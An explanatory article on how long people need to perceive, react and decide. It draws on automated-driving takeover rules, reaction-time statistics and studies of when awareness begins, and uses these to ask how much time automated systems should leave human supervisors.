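# How Long People Take to Perceive, React and Decide, and How Much Time Automated Systems Should Leave Them

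## What a decision window is and what has to be timed

People need time to notice an event, understand it, choose a response and carry it out, and many automated systems finish their own work in less time. Engineers, regulators and military planners therefore have to decide how much time a system should leave its human supervisors, and which tasks allow so little time that a machine has to do them alone. Both decisions depend on how much time the situation allows and how much time a person needs.

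A car that drives itself on the motorway and then hands the task back to the driver shows the difference. *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, a web page from Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency, describes a system that takes over the driving task, controlling steering and speed for extended periods on motorway-type roads. Suppose the driver is watching a film when the car comes to roadworks that the system cannot handle, and an alert tells the driver to take over. Under *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), a United Nations standard, the system must keep driving after the alert begins and must make the alert more insistent within four seconds. If the driver does not respond, the system must normally wait at least ten seconds before it starts braking to a standstill. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows, the car covers about 360 metres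 in ten seconds.

The car allows the driver ten seconds to take over, but researchers have to measure how long the driver needs. They call the time the car allows the time budget. The time the driver needs is the takeover time, which runs from the alert to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 publications on such handovers, cites an earlier analysis that found an average takeover time of 2.7 seconds, with the means of individual studies ranging from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) defines the driver's margin, or takeover buffer, as the time budget minus the takeover time, so a negative buffer means the driver is too late.

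Few drivers have received such an alert. According to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), BMW is dropping its level 3 system from the updated 7 Series this year, and Mercedes-Benz will probably do the same with two of its models. But the handover is still a useful example because researchers have studied it closely and regulators have set numerical requirements for it.

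### The time a situation allows

A decision window runs from the moment a person receives the relevant information to the last moment their action can still change the outcome. Researchers in automated driving call it the "time budget". Both the start and the end of the window are easy to misjudge.

The window opens when the information reaches the person, which may be well after it reaches the machine. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), says investigators found that the safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. Her window could open only when she looked up, however much warning the road and the car's sensors offered.

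The window also closes before the event that the person is trying to prevent. If a load has fallen from a lorry and lies still 130 metres ahead of a car travelling at 130 km/h, or 36 metres per second, the car will hit it in 3.6 seconds without braking. Braking hard, at 8 m/s², the car needs about 82 metres to stop. The driver therefore has to start braking within the first 48 metres, which the car covers in 1.3 seconds. Counting the time to the impact would overstate the window almost threefold.

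The length of the window also depends on which outcome the driver has to prevent, so a stated length is of little use unless the outcome is stated too. In the roadworks case, the car may begin its automatic stop ten seconds after the alert, but the driver can still take over while it slows. The regulation normally limits this braking to 4 m/s², and at that rate a car needs about nine seconds to stop from 130 km/h. The driver therefore has ten seconds to keep the car from starting to brake, and about nineteen to keep it from stopping on the motorway.

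### The time a person requires

The time required is the time a person needs to perceive, understand, decide and act. It varies between people and, for the same person, from one occasion to the next.

Reaction time, the figure people quote most often, covers only a small part of the decision window. It is the time from the onset of a defined signal to the start of a response, measured in an experiment where, for example, a participant presses a button when a light comes on. For an expected signal, it is about a fifth of a second. The participant knows in advance what the signal will be and how to respond, which a driver looking up from a film does not.

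That driver lacks situation awareness, which human-factors researchers divide into three levels. The first is perceiving what is present, such as cones, an arrow sign or a lorry in the next lane. The second is understanding what it means, in this case that the lane is about to close. The third is projecting what will happen, for example that the lorry will be alongside when the lane runs out. A driver can act after reaching only the first level, and can have their hands on the wheel before reaching any of them. Liang and colleagues cite findings that the time drivers take to get physically ready hardly changes between scenarios, perhaps because the movement is largely reflexive. They therefore measure takeover time up to the driver's first conscious input.

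Under the United Nations regulation, a driver can end the automatic mode during an alert by taking hold of the steering wheel, provided that the system also confirms the driver is attentive. But the system may count a driver as attentive just because their gaze or head is directed towards the road or the mirrors. Gaze and head direction are evidence of the first level of situation awareness, but provide very little evidence of the second and third.

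Some tasks also call for deliberation, which means weighing reasons or working through consequences before choosing, rather than recognising an answer at once. The EDPS gives the example of an operator who may need less time to check whether a picture shows a person driving than to judge whether it shows an offence. Both tasks use the same picture and could use the same screen and buttons, but a designer can learn almost nothing about the time needed for the second from a time measured for the first.

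The processes that have to fit together in a supervised system run on timescales from milliseconds to months. The motion sensor in *Temporal processing of self-motion*, a laboratory study of how quickly people notice that they are moving, took 1,000 readings a second. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that governments adopted new rules for automated vehicles on 24 June 2026, to take effect in January 2027.

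| Order of magnitude | What takes about this long |
|---|---|
| A millisecond | One reading from a fast sensor |
| Tenths of a second | A person's reaction to a signal they expect |
| Seconds | Grasping an unexpected situation and making a first response |
| Minutes or more | Deliberating on a hard question |
| Days to months | An institution deciding on a rule and putting it into force |

The longest time in the bottom row is more than ten billion times the time in the top row. The terms "human speed" and "machine speed" are therefore too coarse to determine whether a system leaves people enough time. A system can be far too fast for deliberation and still leave plenty of time for a trained reaction.

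### Who acts when the time runs out

A window that is too short causes different problems in two common arrangements. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. If time runs out, the action does not happen, or the person approves it without really looking. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a person intervenes, so the action goes ahead if time runs out.

From 2017, police in Durham, England, used a system with a human in the loop. An algorithm rated a suspect's risk of reoffending, and an officer made the final decision. The EDPS notes that the officers frequently followed the rating, so their formal power to decide does not prove that they used the time to decide. The driver of the self-driving car is on the loop, because the car keeps driving by itself and the driver can override it.

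In such systems, a minimum time can be either a threshold, where the machine does the task if the situation allows less time, or a floor, where the machine must wait at least that long for a person. "Minimum decision window" is used here in the second sense, to mean a rule that sets the shortest decision window a system must leave.

The United Nations regulation contains both a floor and a threshold. The floor is the ten-second wait, except in a severe failure, when the car may begin its stop immediately. The threshold is a braking rate. The car must make an emergency manoeuvre on its own once braking at less than 5 m/s² can no longer prevent a collision. For a stationary obstacle, the time left before impact at that point is the speed divided by twice the braking rate, which gives 3.6 seconds at 130 km/h and 1.7 seconds at 60 km/h. The 130 km/h figure applies to the fallen load, where a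 driver would have 1.3 seconds to begin braking hard, about half the average takeover time. During the emergency manoeuvre, the car may delay its response to the driver's attempt to switch the system off.

People still made the decision behind that manoeuvre, but they made it earlier. Regulators and manufacturers decided when a car may brake by itself and how hard, and the driver switched the system on. This is prior authorisation, a human decision made in advance about which actions a machine may take by itself and within what limits. A threshold argument is incomplete without it, because showing that a task is too fast for people does not show that a machine does it acceptably.

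Some rules require a minimum time without specifying it in seconds, which leaves somebody else to work out the figure and justify it. The part of Britain's Automated Vehicles Act entitled *Regulatory scheme for automated vehicles* (2024) requires the Secretary of State to secure, as far as is reasonably practicable, a period "long enough for the user-in-charge to prepare to assume, and assume, control". Users with disabilities must be able to perceive the alert, and the car must cope safely if nobody responds. The rules of June 2026 take a similar approach. According to Mondaq's legal summary, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, they cover cars whose driver must remain available and prescribe no fixed performance figures. Instead, a manufacturer has to demonstrate that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

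### Why the average is the wrong figure

That person will usually start from a published mean, which is misleading because most responses are fairly quick and a smaller number are much slower. *Distinguishing between the exponential and Lindley distributions*, an article on the statistics of psychological data, describes this pattern, and *Correctness and response time distributions in the MemTrax continuous recognition task* reports it in a memory test. The distribution is called right-skewed because its long tail points to the right on a graph. A response cannot come before its signal, but there is no comparable limit on how late it can come, because a person may be looking elsewhere, doubt what they saw or fumble the control.

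*On the efficacy of procedures to normalize Ex-Gaussian distributions* calls the skew in reaction times a near-universal finding, with one known exception, and gives the oldest explanation, which is that two processes occur in sequence. The time for the central decision follows an exponential distribution, in which short times are the most common and longer ones are steadily rarer. The time for selecting and making the movement follows a bell curve. The sum of the two times follows the ex-Gaussian distribution, which has three parameters: the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the bell-curve part, and the mean τ of the exponential part. The overall mean is μ + τ. Researchers still argue over whether the two parts match real mental processes, but the curve generally fits the data well, which is enough for setting a time.

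Some invented figures show how much this matters. Take a task with μ = 2 seconds, σ = 0.3 and τ = 1.

| Window set at | Length | Responses that come too late |
|---|---|---|
| The most common response time | 2.4 s | 70% |
| The median | 2.7 s | 50% |
| The mean | 3.0 s | 38% |
| The 95th percentile | 5.0 s | 5% |
| The 99th percentile | 6.7 s | 1% |

*Temporal processing of self-motion* rejects the mean for skewed data in favor of the most common value. That suits a laboratory describing a typical response, but a window set at the most common value would be worse than one set at the mean, because seven in ten responses would be late. Adding a standard deviation to the mean does not fully solve the problem either. A designer who knew both figures for this task and assumed a bell curve would expect 5.4 seconds to cover 99% of responses, but more than 3% would still be late, instead of the planned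 1%.

Some drivers take much longer than others to take over from an automated car. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues list, the median was 3.5 seconds and the slowest driver took 6.7. They warn that a time budget based on the mean underestimates what slower drivers need. But if an alert comes very early, drivers may mistake it for a false alarm.

The two uses of a minimum depend on opposite ends of the distribution of response times. A floor is meant to protect people who are slow on that occasion, so it has to come from the slow end. The claim that no person could do a task in time has to come from the fast end, because one person who does it reliably refutes the claim. Between these ends, there is a range of windows in which some people succeed and others fail. Many disputes about "human reaction time" concern windows in this range, with one side citing fast responses and the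 other citing slow ones.

### The order of work

Someone who has to set a minimum, or to judge one, can take the questions in this order.

1. Name the act required. "Take over" might mean touching the wheel, making a first deliberate steering movement or merging safely into the next lane, and each has its own time.
2. Estimate the stages of that act: detecting the signal, understanding the situation, choosing and moving. Include deliberation if the choice calls for it.
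3. Correct for real conditions. Participants in a laboratory know that a signal is coming, while the person on duty may be tired, busy or watching a film.
4. Compare the result with the time available, measured to the last useful moment for a stated outcome. For a floor, use the slow end of the distribution.
5. Choose an arrangement. If the window is long enough, a person can work in the loop or on it. If it is too short, the designer can try to lengthen it, rely on prior authorisation or leave the task unautomated.
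6. Test the arrangement with the people who will use it, under the conditions they will face, and count how many of them respond too late.

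## Estimating how fast a person can detect, react and choose

Pressing a button as soon as something appears is about the simplest task a supervisor can have. In *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015) gave this task to 1,469 adults in New Zealand, aged 18 to 65. A bull's-eye appeared to the left or right of a central cross every second or two, and the participants pressed a mouse button with an index finger. They took 231 milliseconds (ms) on average. The screen and the mouse accounted for about 18 ms of this, so the participants themselves took about 213 ms.

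Psychologists call this a simple reaction time, because there is only one response to make. It rose by only about half a millisecond per year of age, so a 60-year-old was typically some 20 ms slower than a 20-year-old. Sex and education made no difference. The standard deviation was 40 ms among one person's presses and 27 ms among different people's averages, so a single press is a poor measure of who is fast.

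Other large studies of simple reaction time found means from 233 ms to almost 400 ms. Woods and colleagues suspect that equipment contributed to the differences, since computers can add up to 100 ms to the measured time. In the nineteenth century, Francis Galton measured 181 to 189 ms, and some later researchers took the gap between his figures and modern ones as evidence that people had become slower. An estimate of how fast people are should exclude the equipment's delay, but an estimate of how long a response window must be should include it, because the operator's screen and button will also add delays.

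### From the eye to the hand

Part of the 213 ms is the time the signal takes to travel through the nervous system. *Precise Spiking Motifs in Neurobiological and Neuromorphic Data* (Grimaldi, Gruel and colleagues, 2022) lists when activity reaches each stage in macaque monkeys. The signal leaves the retina after 20 to 40 ms and passes to the primary visual cortex, which handles edges and other simple features. It then goes to the inferotemporal cortex, which is involved in recognising objects, and on to the motor cortex, which commands the muscles.

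Human brains are larger than macaque brains, but their nerves conduct at about the same maximum speed, so signals take longer to travel the same pathway. Activity reaches the primary visual cortex after about 45 ms in a macaque and 60 ms in a person. Multiplying the other macaque times by the same ratio gives rough estimates for humans.

| Activity reaches | Macaque | Person (scaled up by a third) |
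|---|---|---|
| Primary visual cortex | 40–60 ms | 55–80 ms |
| Inferotemporal cortex | 80–100 ms | 105–135 ms |
| Motor cortex | 140–190 ms | 185–255 ms |
| Finger muscles | 180–260 ms | 240–345 ms |

Human measurements support the first row. *High‐gamma oscillations precede visual steady‐state responses*, a study that used electrodes placed directly on the brain, found a delay of 60 to 68 ms. The last row is slower than an average button press, probably because the route in the table runs through brain areas that identify objects, and people waiting for a bull's-eye do not need to identify anything.

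To estimate detection time, Woods and colleagues used a finger-tapping test to measure how quickly each participant could start a movement, and subtracted the result from that person's reaction time. By this estimate, detecting the bull's-eye took an average of 131 ms. Older participants detected it as quickly as younger ones but took longer to move the finger.

### Subtracting one task from another

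The Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders used this kind of subtraction in *Die Schnelligkeit psychischer Processe* (1868). He listed twelve steps between a signal and a response, from the signal's effect on the sense organ to the moment the muscle overcomes the resistance of the recording device. He could not time most of them directly, so he added a mental step to a task and measured how much longer the task took.

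In one experiment, he heard a vowel and repeated it as fast as he could, under three different rules.

| Rule | Mean time |
|---|---|
| Repeat a vowel that he knew in advance | 201 ms |
| Respond to one particular vowel and stay silent for the others | 237 ms |
| Repeat whichever vowel he heard | 284 ms |

Under the second rule, Donders had to recognise the vowel but did not have to choose what to say, because his mouth was already in position. Subtracting the first reaction time from the second gives 36 ms for recognition, and subtracting the second from the third gives 47 ms for choosing. Donders averaged these differences with those between his fastest responses to get 39 ms for recognition and 36 ms for choosing. He was the only participant, and all the results came from one evening.

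The subtraction gives the right answer only if the added step leaves every other step unchanged, and Donders's results cast doubt on that. Naming whichever vowel appeared in print added about twice as much time as naming whichever vowel he heard, but responding to only one printed vowel added hardly more time than responding to only one heard vowel. He explained that he could hold the shape of a single letter in mind beforehand. If he was right, he recognized a printed vowel faster when he had to respond to only one than when he had to name any of them, so the difference between the two tasks includes some recognition time as well as the time taken to choose.

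Donders had raised a similar objection to an earlier measurement of the speed of nerves. He argued that a person who enters a room by one of two doors, to do something different there each time, will not always take the same time to leave by a third. Alexander, Trengove and van Leeuwen (2015), in *Donders is dead*, apply this objection to the subtraction method in general. They argue that because waves of activity travel across the whole cortex and change from trial to trial, brain activity is not a sum of separate parts that a researcher can subtract. Their argument is mainly about brain imaging and applies less directly to differences in button-press times.

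*Trial-by-trial detection of cognitive events in neural time-series* (Weindel, van Maanen and Borst, 2024) describes how to time the stages without comparing two tasks. The method searches recordings of the brain's electrical activity for patterns that recur in the same order on every trial, and uses them to estimate when each event happened between the signal and the response. It still assumes that the events come one after another. Stage times can show someone setting a time window where the time goes, but the total should come from people doing the complete task.

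### Recognising a picture

A supervisor usually has to recognise what is on the screen, which takes longer than noticing that something is there. Thorpe, Fize and Marlot (1996), in *Speed of processing in the human visual system*, flashed previously unseen photographs for 20 ms each and asked people whether each one contained an animal. About 150 ms after a photograph appeared, electrical activity at the front of the head began to differ between photographs with and without an animal. The researchers concluded that the visual processing needed for the task takes less than 150 ms.

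The hand moves much later than the difference in brain activity at 150 ms. Milosavljevic, Koch and Rangel (2011), in *Consumers can make decisions*, cite a median response time of 445 ms for the animal task. Quoting 150 ms as the time a person needs to recognise a scene therefore leaves out two thirds of the time before the person does anything. The difference in brain activity also does not establish that the person is aware of the animal by 150 ms.

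Practice does little to speed up people's fastest responses. In a later version of the task, people who trained on the same photographs every day for three weeks got better at the difficult ones, but their fastest responses did not get faster.

### The claim about 13 milliseconds

A much smaller number comes from Potter, Wyble and colleagues (2013), in *Detecting meaning in RSVP at 13 ms per picture*. RSVP, or rapid serial visual presentation, means showing pictures one after another in the same place. Participants saw six or twelve photographs without gaps, for 13 to 80 ms each, and had to say whether one matched a short description such as "bear catching fish". Half read the description before the pictures and half read it afterwards. Both groups did better than chance at every speed.

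In the six-picture experiment, participants who said yes then had to choose which of two photographs fitting the description they had seen. They chose correctly 73% of the time, averaged over all speeds. Those who had missed the picture did no better than chance.

Many researchers hold that people see something consciously only after signals have travelled up through the visual areas and back down again, which would take at least 50 ms. Potter and colleagues argue from this result that a single upward pass is enough.

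The weakness of the 13 ms figure is that it depends heavily on what the screen shows after each picture. A picture can leave a trace in the visual system for 200 to 300 ms unless another image erases it. Potter's team relied on the neighbouring photographs to erase it, but many photographs contain plain areas, such as sky, that may leave part of the trace intact. Other researchers repeated the experiment with photographs and got the same result at 13 ms. When they replaced the neighbouring photographs with dense patterns of coloured lines, people did no better than chance at 13 or 27 ms but succeeded at 53 ms.

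Even if the figure is right, it is an exposure time, though people sometimes quote it as a response time. Potter's participants could take as long as they liked to answer, because the question appeared 200 ms after the last picture and stayed on the screen until they pressed a key. In the animal experiment, where researchers timed the answers, the photographs were visible for 20 ms and the median response took more than twenty times as long. An exposure time can help a designer decide how long a warning has to stay on the screen, but the time the system allows has to cover the response as well.

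### Choosing among prepared answers

Choice reaction time is the time a person takes to respond when different signals call for different responses. Published averages vary even more than those for simple reactions. *Age-related slowing of response selection and production* compares large studies that used much the same test, with four signals and four responses. One found a mean of 556 ms in people with an average age of 48, and another found 728 ms in 56-year-olds. A third study, of people with an average age of 40, had a mean 210 ms faster than the slowest one, although the age difference should have accounted for less than 50 ms. Differences in computer equipment may explain some of the remaining gap.

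The time also depends on the number of possible answers. Hick's law, which the psychologist W. E. Hick published in 1952, describes the relationship for *n* equally likely alternatives:

RT = a + b log₂(n + 1)

Here RT is the mean reaction time, and *a* is the part that does not depend on the number of alternatives, such as the time for seeing the signal and moving the hand. The logarithm measures uncertainty in bits, or roughly the number of yes-or-no questions it would take to identify the signal. Adding one to *n* allows for the possibility that no signal comes. Each time n + 1 doubles, the response takes another *b* seconds. With a = 0.2 s and b = 0.15 s, the law gives these times:

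| Alternatives | Bits | Reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.35 s |
| 3 | 2 | 0.50 s |
| 7 | 3 | 0.65 s |
| 15 | 4 | 0.80 s |

People take less than twice as long to respond with seven alternatives as with one, so removing a few buttons from a panel saves less time than a designer might hope.

But *b* shrinks with practice and when the response goes naturally with the signal. Donders's measurements, made more than 80 years before Hick's, include an example. Compared with a simple reaction, naming a printed vowel took him an extra 166 ms when there were two possibilities and 170 ms when there were five. With b = 0.15 s, Hick's law would add 150 ms for going from two possibilities to five, but his averages differed by only 4 ms and his fastest responses by 39 ms. Reading a letter aloud is so familiar that a few more possible letters made little difference.

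Eye movements are a more complete exception. Berryhill, Kveraga and colleagues (2005), in *Effect of uncertainty on the time course for selection*, cite experiments in which the time to start an eye movement did not depend on the number of possible movements. A designer who wants to use Hick's law has to measure *b* with the actual signals and controls, because a value from eye movements would be far too low for a row of similar switches.

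### The trade-off between speed and accuracy

People can answer faster if they accept more mistakes, so a reaction time means little without an error rate. The drift-diffusion model is a standard way to calculate this trade-off when there are two possible answers. Milosavljevic and colleagues write that the model and its variants describe both response times and accuracy well.

Take an operator who has to judge whether a blurred shape is moving left or right, when it is in fact moving right. The model represents the judgement as a running total of evidence that starts at zero. Evidence for the right answer raises the total at an average rate *v*, while noise of size *s* pushes it up and down at random. The operator answers "right" when the total reaches an upper bound at +*a*, and answers "left", wrongly, if it reaches −*a* first. (This *a* is a distance, and has nothing to do with the *a*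 in Hick's law.)

Two formulas follow from this:

Error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(2av/s²))

Mean decision time = (a/v) tanh(av/s²)

The function tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, rises from 0 towards 1 as the number in the brackets grows. The formula for the time follows from the error rate. With v = s = 1 and a bound of 1, 12% of the decisions end at −1 and 88% end at +1, so the average end point is +0.76. The total rises by an average of 1 per second, so the average decision takes 0.76 seconds.

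The model covers only the decision, so a designer has to add the time for sensing the signal and moving the hand. The table uses an invented figure of 0.3 seconds for the two combined.

| Bound | Mean decision time | With sensing and moving | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.23 s | 0.53 s | 27% |
| 1 | 0.76 s | 1.06 s | 12% |
| 2 | 1.93 s | 2.23 s | 2% |

As accuracy improves, each further gain takes more time. Raising the bound from 0.5 to 1 adds about half a second per decision and removes 15 errors per hundred decisions, while raising it from 1 to 2 adds more than a second and removes 10.

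A person who knows that time is short can lower the bound, so an operator given a shorter window may still answer every prompt in time but be wrong more often. Even when the evidence is worthless and v is zero, the total reaches one bound or the other. With a bound of 1, this takes one second on average, and half the answers are wrong. Timely answers are therefore poor evidence that a window is long enough, and a test has to count errors as well as late responses.

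Signal quality matters even more than the table suggests. If rain or a poor display halves *v* and the operator keeps the bound at 1, the mean decision time rises from 0.76 to 0.92 seconds and errors rise from 12% to 27%. To get back to 12%, the operator has to double the bound, which raises the mean decision time to 3.05 seconds, four times as long as with the original signal. A better display may therefore help the operator more than a slightly longer window.

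### Choosing what one prefers

In the tasks so far, the experimenter decides which answer is correct. People take much longer to choose by preference, such as between two snacks, when they are free to take their time. In an experiment by Krajbich and colleagues, cited by Milosavljevic and colleagues, hungry participants choosing between pairs of foods took 1.7 seconds for the easiest choices and 2.7 seconds for the hardest.

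Milosavljevic and colleagues tested how fast people can make such a choice when they try to be quick. Twelve students who had not eaten for three hours each rated 50 familiar snacks and then made 750 choices. For each choice, two snacks appeared for 20 ms, one on each side of the screen, and the student looked towards the preferred one as quickly as possible. Afterwards, the researchers picked one trial at random, and for the next 15 minutes the student could eat only the snack chosen in that trial.

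The students took 404 ms on average to choose, and 73% of the time they chose the snack they had rated higher. This rose from 65% for the hardest pairs to 85% for the easiest. Some of the apparent mistakes may have been real preferences, because each student had rated each snack only once.

The researchers also estimated how quickly each student could choose better than by guessing. They sorted the student's responses from fastest to slowest and found the time from which accuracy stayed above chance. This time averaged 313 ms and ranged from 209 to 394 ms. These figures are relevant to a claim that nobody could choose in a given time, but they don't show how long people need to choose reliably, because they only require accuracy slightly above chance.

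The table compares these results with others that the researchers obtained or cite. The typical times are means, except for the animal task, which is a median.

| Task | Response | Typical time | Fastest above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look towards the only picture on the screen | Eye movement | 183 ms | 114 ms |
| Find which of two photographs contains an animal | Eye movement | 228 ms | 120 ms |
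| Compare two single-digit numbers | Eye movement | 306 ms | 230 ms |
| Choose a snack as fast as possible | Eye movement | 404 ms | 313 ms |
| Choose a snack once confident | Eye movement | 572 ms | 365 ms |
| Choose a snack as fast as possible | Button press | 632 ms | 418 ms |

Looking towards a single picture requires no comparison of values. Four of the students did both that task and the fast snack choice, and the snack choice took them 235 ms longer. Milosavljevic and colleagues treat this difference as an upper estimate of the time spent valuing and comparing the snacks, because the single-picture task was also visually easier and the students already knew the pictures. This is the same subtraction method that Donders used, and it has the same weakness.

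When the students waited until they felt confident, they took about 150 ms longer and their accuracy rose by almost 10 percentage points. The researchers could not tell whether several more seconds would have helped further or whether the students were already close to their best.

Choices from a larger set are slower still. Studies that Milosavljevic and colleagues cite found times of 6 to 18 seconds for choices among six to twelve options. With the values used above, Hick's law gives 0.62 seconds for six options and 0.76 seconds for twelve. The law assumes that the person already knows which response belongs to which signal. Someone looking along a shelf has to find, inspect and compare the options, and an operator with an unfamiliar menu has to do much the same.

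### Known signals, prepared answers and alert people

Most of the times shorter than a second were measured in people who knew what was coming. The participants in New Zealand had 20 practice trials and then saw the same bull's-eye 120 times in about four minutes. The students had rated all 50 snacks before they chose between any of them. Donders had his mouth in position for the vowel. The participants also had nothing else to do. The snack experiment made the students look at a cross in the middle of the screen for 0.8 seconds before each pair appeared.

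The analysis can also make people look faster and more dependable. Woods and colleagues counted any press later than one second as a miss and left it out of the average. They also excluded 19 people with unexplained poor accuracy, who had responded properly to only about 65% of the signals. These choices are sensible in a study of how fast the nervous system works, but they remove the late and missed responses that matter most when setting a floor on the time people are given. The remaining people still gave no valid response to about 3% of the signals.

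The 0.65 seconds for seven alternatives is a reasonable estimate only for someone who is already watching the right screen, knows what each signal means and has a hand at the controls. People take longer to respond to a signal they don't expect, which is one reason braking times on the road are longer than reaction times in a laboratory. Someone who has no prepared answer to a question may need to deliberate for minutes.

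## Establishing when a person becomes aware of an event or of their own decision

A person can press a button about a fifth of a second after a light comes on, but the press does not show when they became aware of the light. Awareness is conscious experience of an event or of one's own intention, and no instrument detects it directly. Researchers instead record people's brain activity while asking them what they experienced, then look for the moment when the recordings for things people saw begin to differ from those for things they missed.

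The moment when a person becomes aware of an event is hard to establish, because the difference may reflect something that happens before or after awareness. Decisions are even harder to time, because an experimenter knows exactly when a picture appeared on a screen but has no independent record of when a participant made up their mind.

### From the first sweep to wider activity

*Consciously detecting and recognizing a past visual word* (Rimsky Robert, Lisi and colleagues, 2026) divides the brain's response to a picture into three stages. First, activity spreads from the eye through the visual areas, reaching the highest within about 100 ms. The higher areas then send signals back to the lower ones, and this feedback stabilises the brain's representation of the picture. Finally, activity spreads beyond the visual system to frontal and parietal areas, which are involved in attention and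 many other mental functions.

Most researchers think people are not yet aware of anything during the first sweep, although Potter and colleagues concluded the opposite from their 13 ms pictures. The main dispute is about the other two stages. Supporters of recurrent processing theory hold that feedback within the visual areas is enough for awareness. Supporters of global neuronal workspace theory hold that people become aware of something only when information about it spreads widely through the brain, so that they can use it for many purposes. Feedback starts before the wider spread, so awareness starts earlier if the first theory is right.

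About 200 ms after a picture appears, electrodes on the back of the scalp record a more negative voltage if the person sees the picture than if they miss it. This "visual awareness negativity" fits the feedback theory, while the workspace theory fits the P3b, a positive wave that begins at about 300 ms and is usually largest over the parietal part of the scalp.

In *Towards a bridge between intracerebral and surface EEG signatures of conscious report*, Lozito, Lasaponara and colleagues (2026) found evidence that awareness begins late. They tested ten epilepsy patients who had electrodes inside their brains for medical reasons. A faint striped patch appeared for 16 ms, at a contrast that let each patient see it about half the time. The patients then said which way it tilted and whether they had seen it. Between 350 and 500 ms after the patch appeared, the voltage at the front of the scalp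 was more positive for patches they saw than for those they missed.

Inside the brain, one group of sites responded briefly and early, from 120 to 340 ms. At another group, activity built up gradually from 230 to 490 ms, and activity there better predicted the difference at the scalp. But most of the scalp electrodes were at the front or sides of the head, so the researchers had little chance of finding an early negativity at the back. They also pooled all ten patients' trials as if one person had produced them.

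### Why reporting confuses the timing

The patients knew they would have to say whether they had seen the patch. When they saw it, they also had to remember it, judge it and get ready to answer, and any of these could produce a difference at 350 ms. In *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, a review of 37 articles on recordings inside the human brain, Stockart, Robin and colleagues (2026) warn that such after-effects are easy to mistake for awareness itself.

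They also warn of the reverse mistake of dating awareness too early. People may be more alert or attentive on the trials when they see the stimulus, so their brain activity can differ before they become aware of it. Rimsky Robert and colleagues note that some studies have even found differences before the stimulus appeared, which cannot be awareness of it. The earliest difference between seen and unseen trials is therefore no safer a marker of when awareness begins than the largest one.

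Delaying the answer helps separate awareness from the preparation of a response. In two studies that Stockart and colleagues describe, patients looked at faint gratings and could not prepare their answer until 650 ms had passed. Prefrontal areas, at the front of the brain, were still more active for gratings that the patients saw. In the second study, the onset times of this activity fell into two clusters. The researchers suggested that the earlier cluster reflects awareness and the later one reflects what follows it. But patients can still think about what they saw before they can prepare a finger movement, so the delay does not fully isolate awareness.

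A stricter remedy is to ask participants for no answer. Stockart and colleagues trained a computer program to tell seen faces from unseen ones, using the brain activity of patients who pressed a button whenever they saw a face. When the patients merely watched, the program could also distinguish stronger images from fainter ones using activity in the visual areas, but not using activity in the parietal or frontal areas. This is evidence against the idea that frontal activity is part of awareness, but it is not decisive, because electrodes inside the brain cover only some of it and can miss a signal.

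Across the studies in the review, brain responses that might reflect visual awareness start at about 250 ms, in higher visual and prefrontal areas. Researchers still disagree about whether the prefrontal responses are part of awareness or only follow it.

Hense, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct electrophysiological correlates of low- and high-level visual consciousness*, tried to reduce the after-effects by giving people something else to do. Participants counted large black rectangles as they crossed the middle of a screen, while patterns of lines appeared in the background. On some trials, 32 bright lines that formed a simple face joined the pattern for 300 ms. The researchers told one group nothing about the bright lines, a second group to expect lines, and a third group to expect a face. They waited until later to ask people what they had seen, and kept only those whose answers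 matched what they had been led to expect. This left 32 people who noticed nothing, 23 who saw lines and 30 who saw a face, although all of them had looked at the same images.

Between 190 and 315 ms, the voltage at the back of the head was more negative in people who saw lines than in people who noticed nothing. In people who saw the face, this negativity began at about the same time but lasted until at least 350 ms, where the analysis of negative waves stopped. Unlike the people who saw only lines, they also had an additional negativity on the right side of the head from 233 ms and two positive waves between 350 and 600 ms. The researchers found no difference in the P3b between any of the groups.

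If people can see a face without a detectable P3b, the wave is a poor marker of when awareness begins. The other late waves are harder to interpret, because they may be part of seeing lines as a face or may reflect the extra interest that a face arouses. Because the researchers did not ask after each trial, they cannot tell on which trials a person saw the face. Telling people about the face may also have changed what they expected and attended to. Those who saw it miscounted by 13% on average, and those who noticed nothing by 9%, although the researchers found no sign that this explained the differences in brain activity.

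### Testing the late account

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) tests some predictions of the workspace theory against those of integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to a network's ability to influence itself. Supporters of integrated information theory expect to find the relevant network mainly at the back of the brain. Supporters of both theories agreed to the test in advance and helped write the predictions and the criteria for failure. Neutral teams then collected and analysed data from 256 people.

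The participants looked at faces, objects, letters and invented letter shapes, each for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Under the workspace theory, prefrontal areas should produce a burst of activity, called ignition, about 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after a picture appears. A second burst should follow when the picture disappears, because the person then becomes aware of a blank screen. Under integrated information theory, areas at the back of the brain should stay active and synchronized with one another for as long as the person sees the picture.

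The results challenged both theories. The researchers could tell from prefrontal activity whether a picture showed a face or an object, but only briefly, at around 0.2 to 0.4 seconds. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes in the main analysis picked up the predicted pair of bursts. The researchers also found little prefrontal activity that indicated which way a face was turned, although the participants could plainly see it. Some sites at the back of the brain stayed active for as long as the picture was there, but the researchers did not find the lasting synchrony that integrated information theory requires.

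All the pictures were easy to see, so the experiment could not compare seen pictures with unseen ones and does not show when awareness starts. But it makes ignition less convincing as a marker of that moment, because the participants' experience changed when a blank screen replaced a picture, and the expected burst of brain activity did not accompany the change. Supporters of the workspace theory can still keep its core and revise their view of which brain areas are involved.

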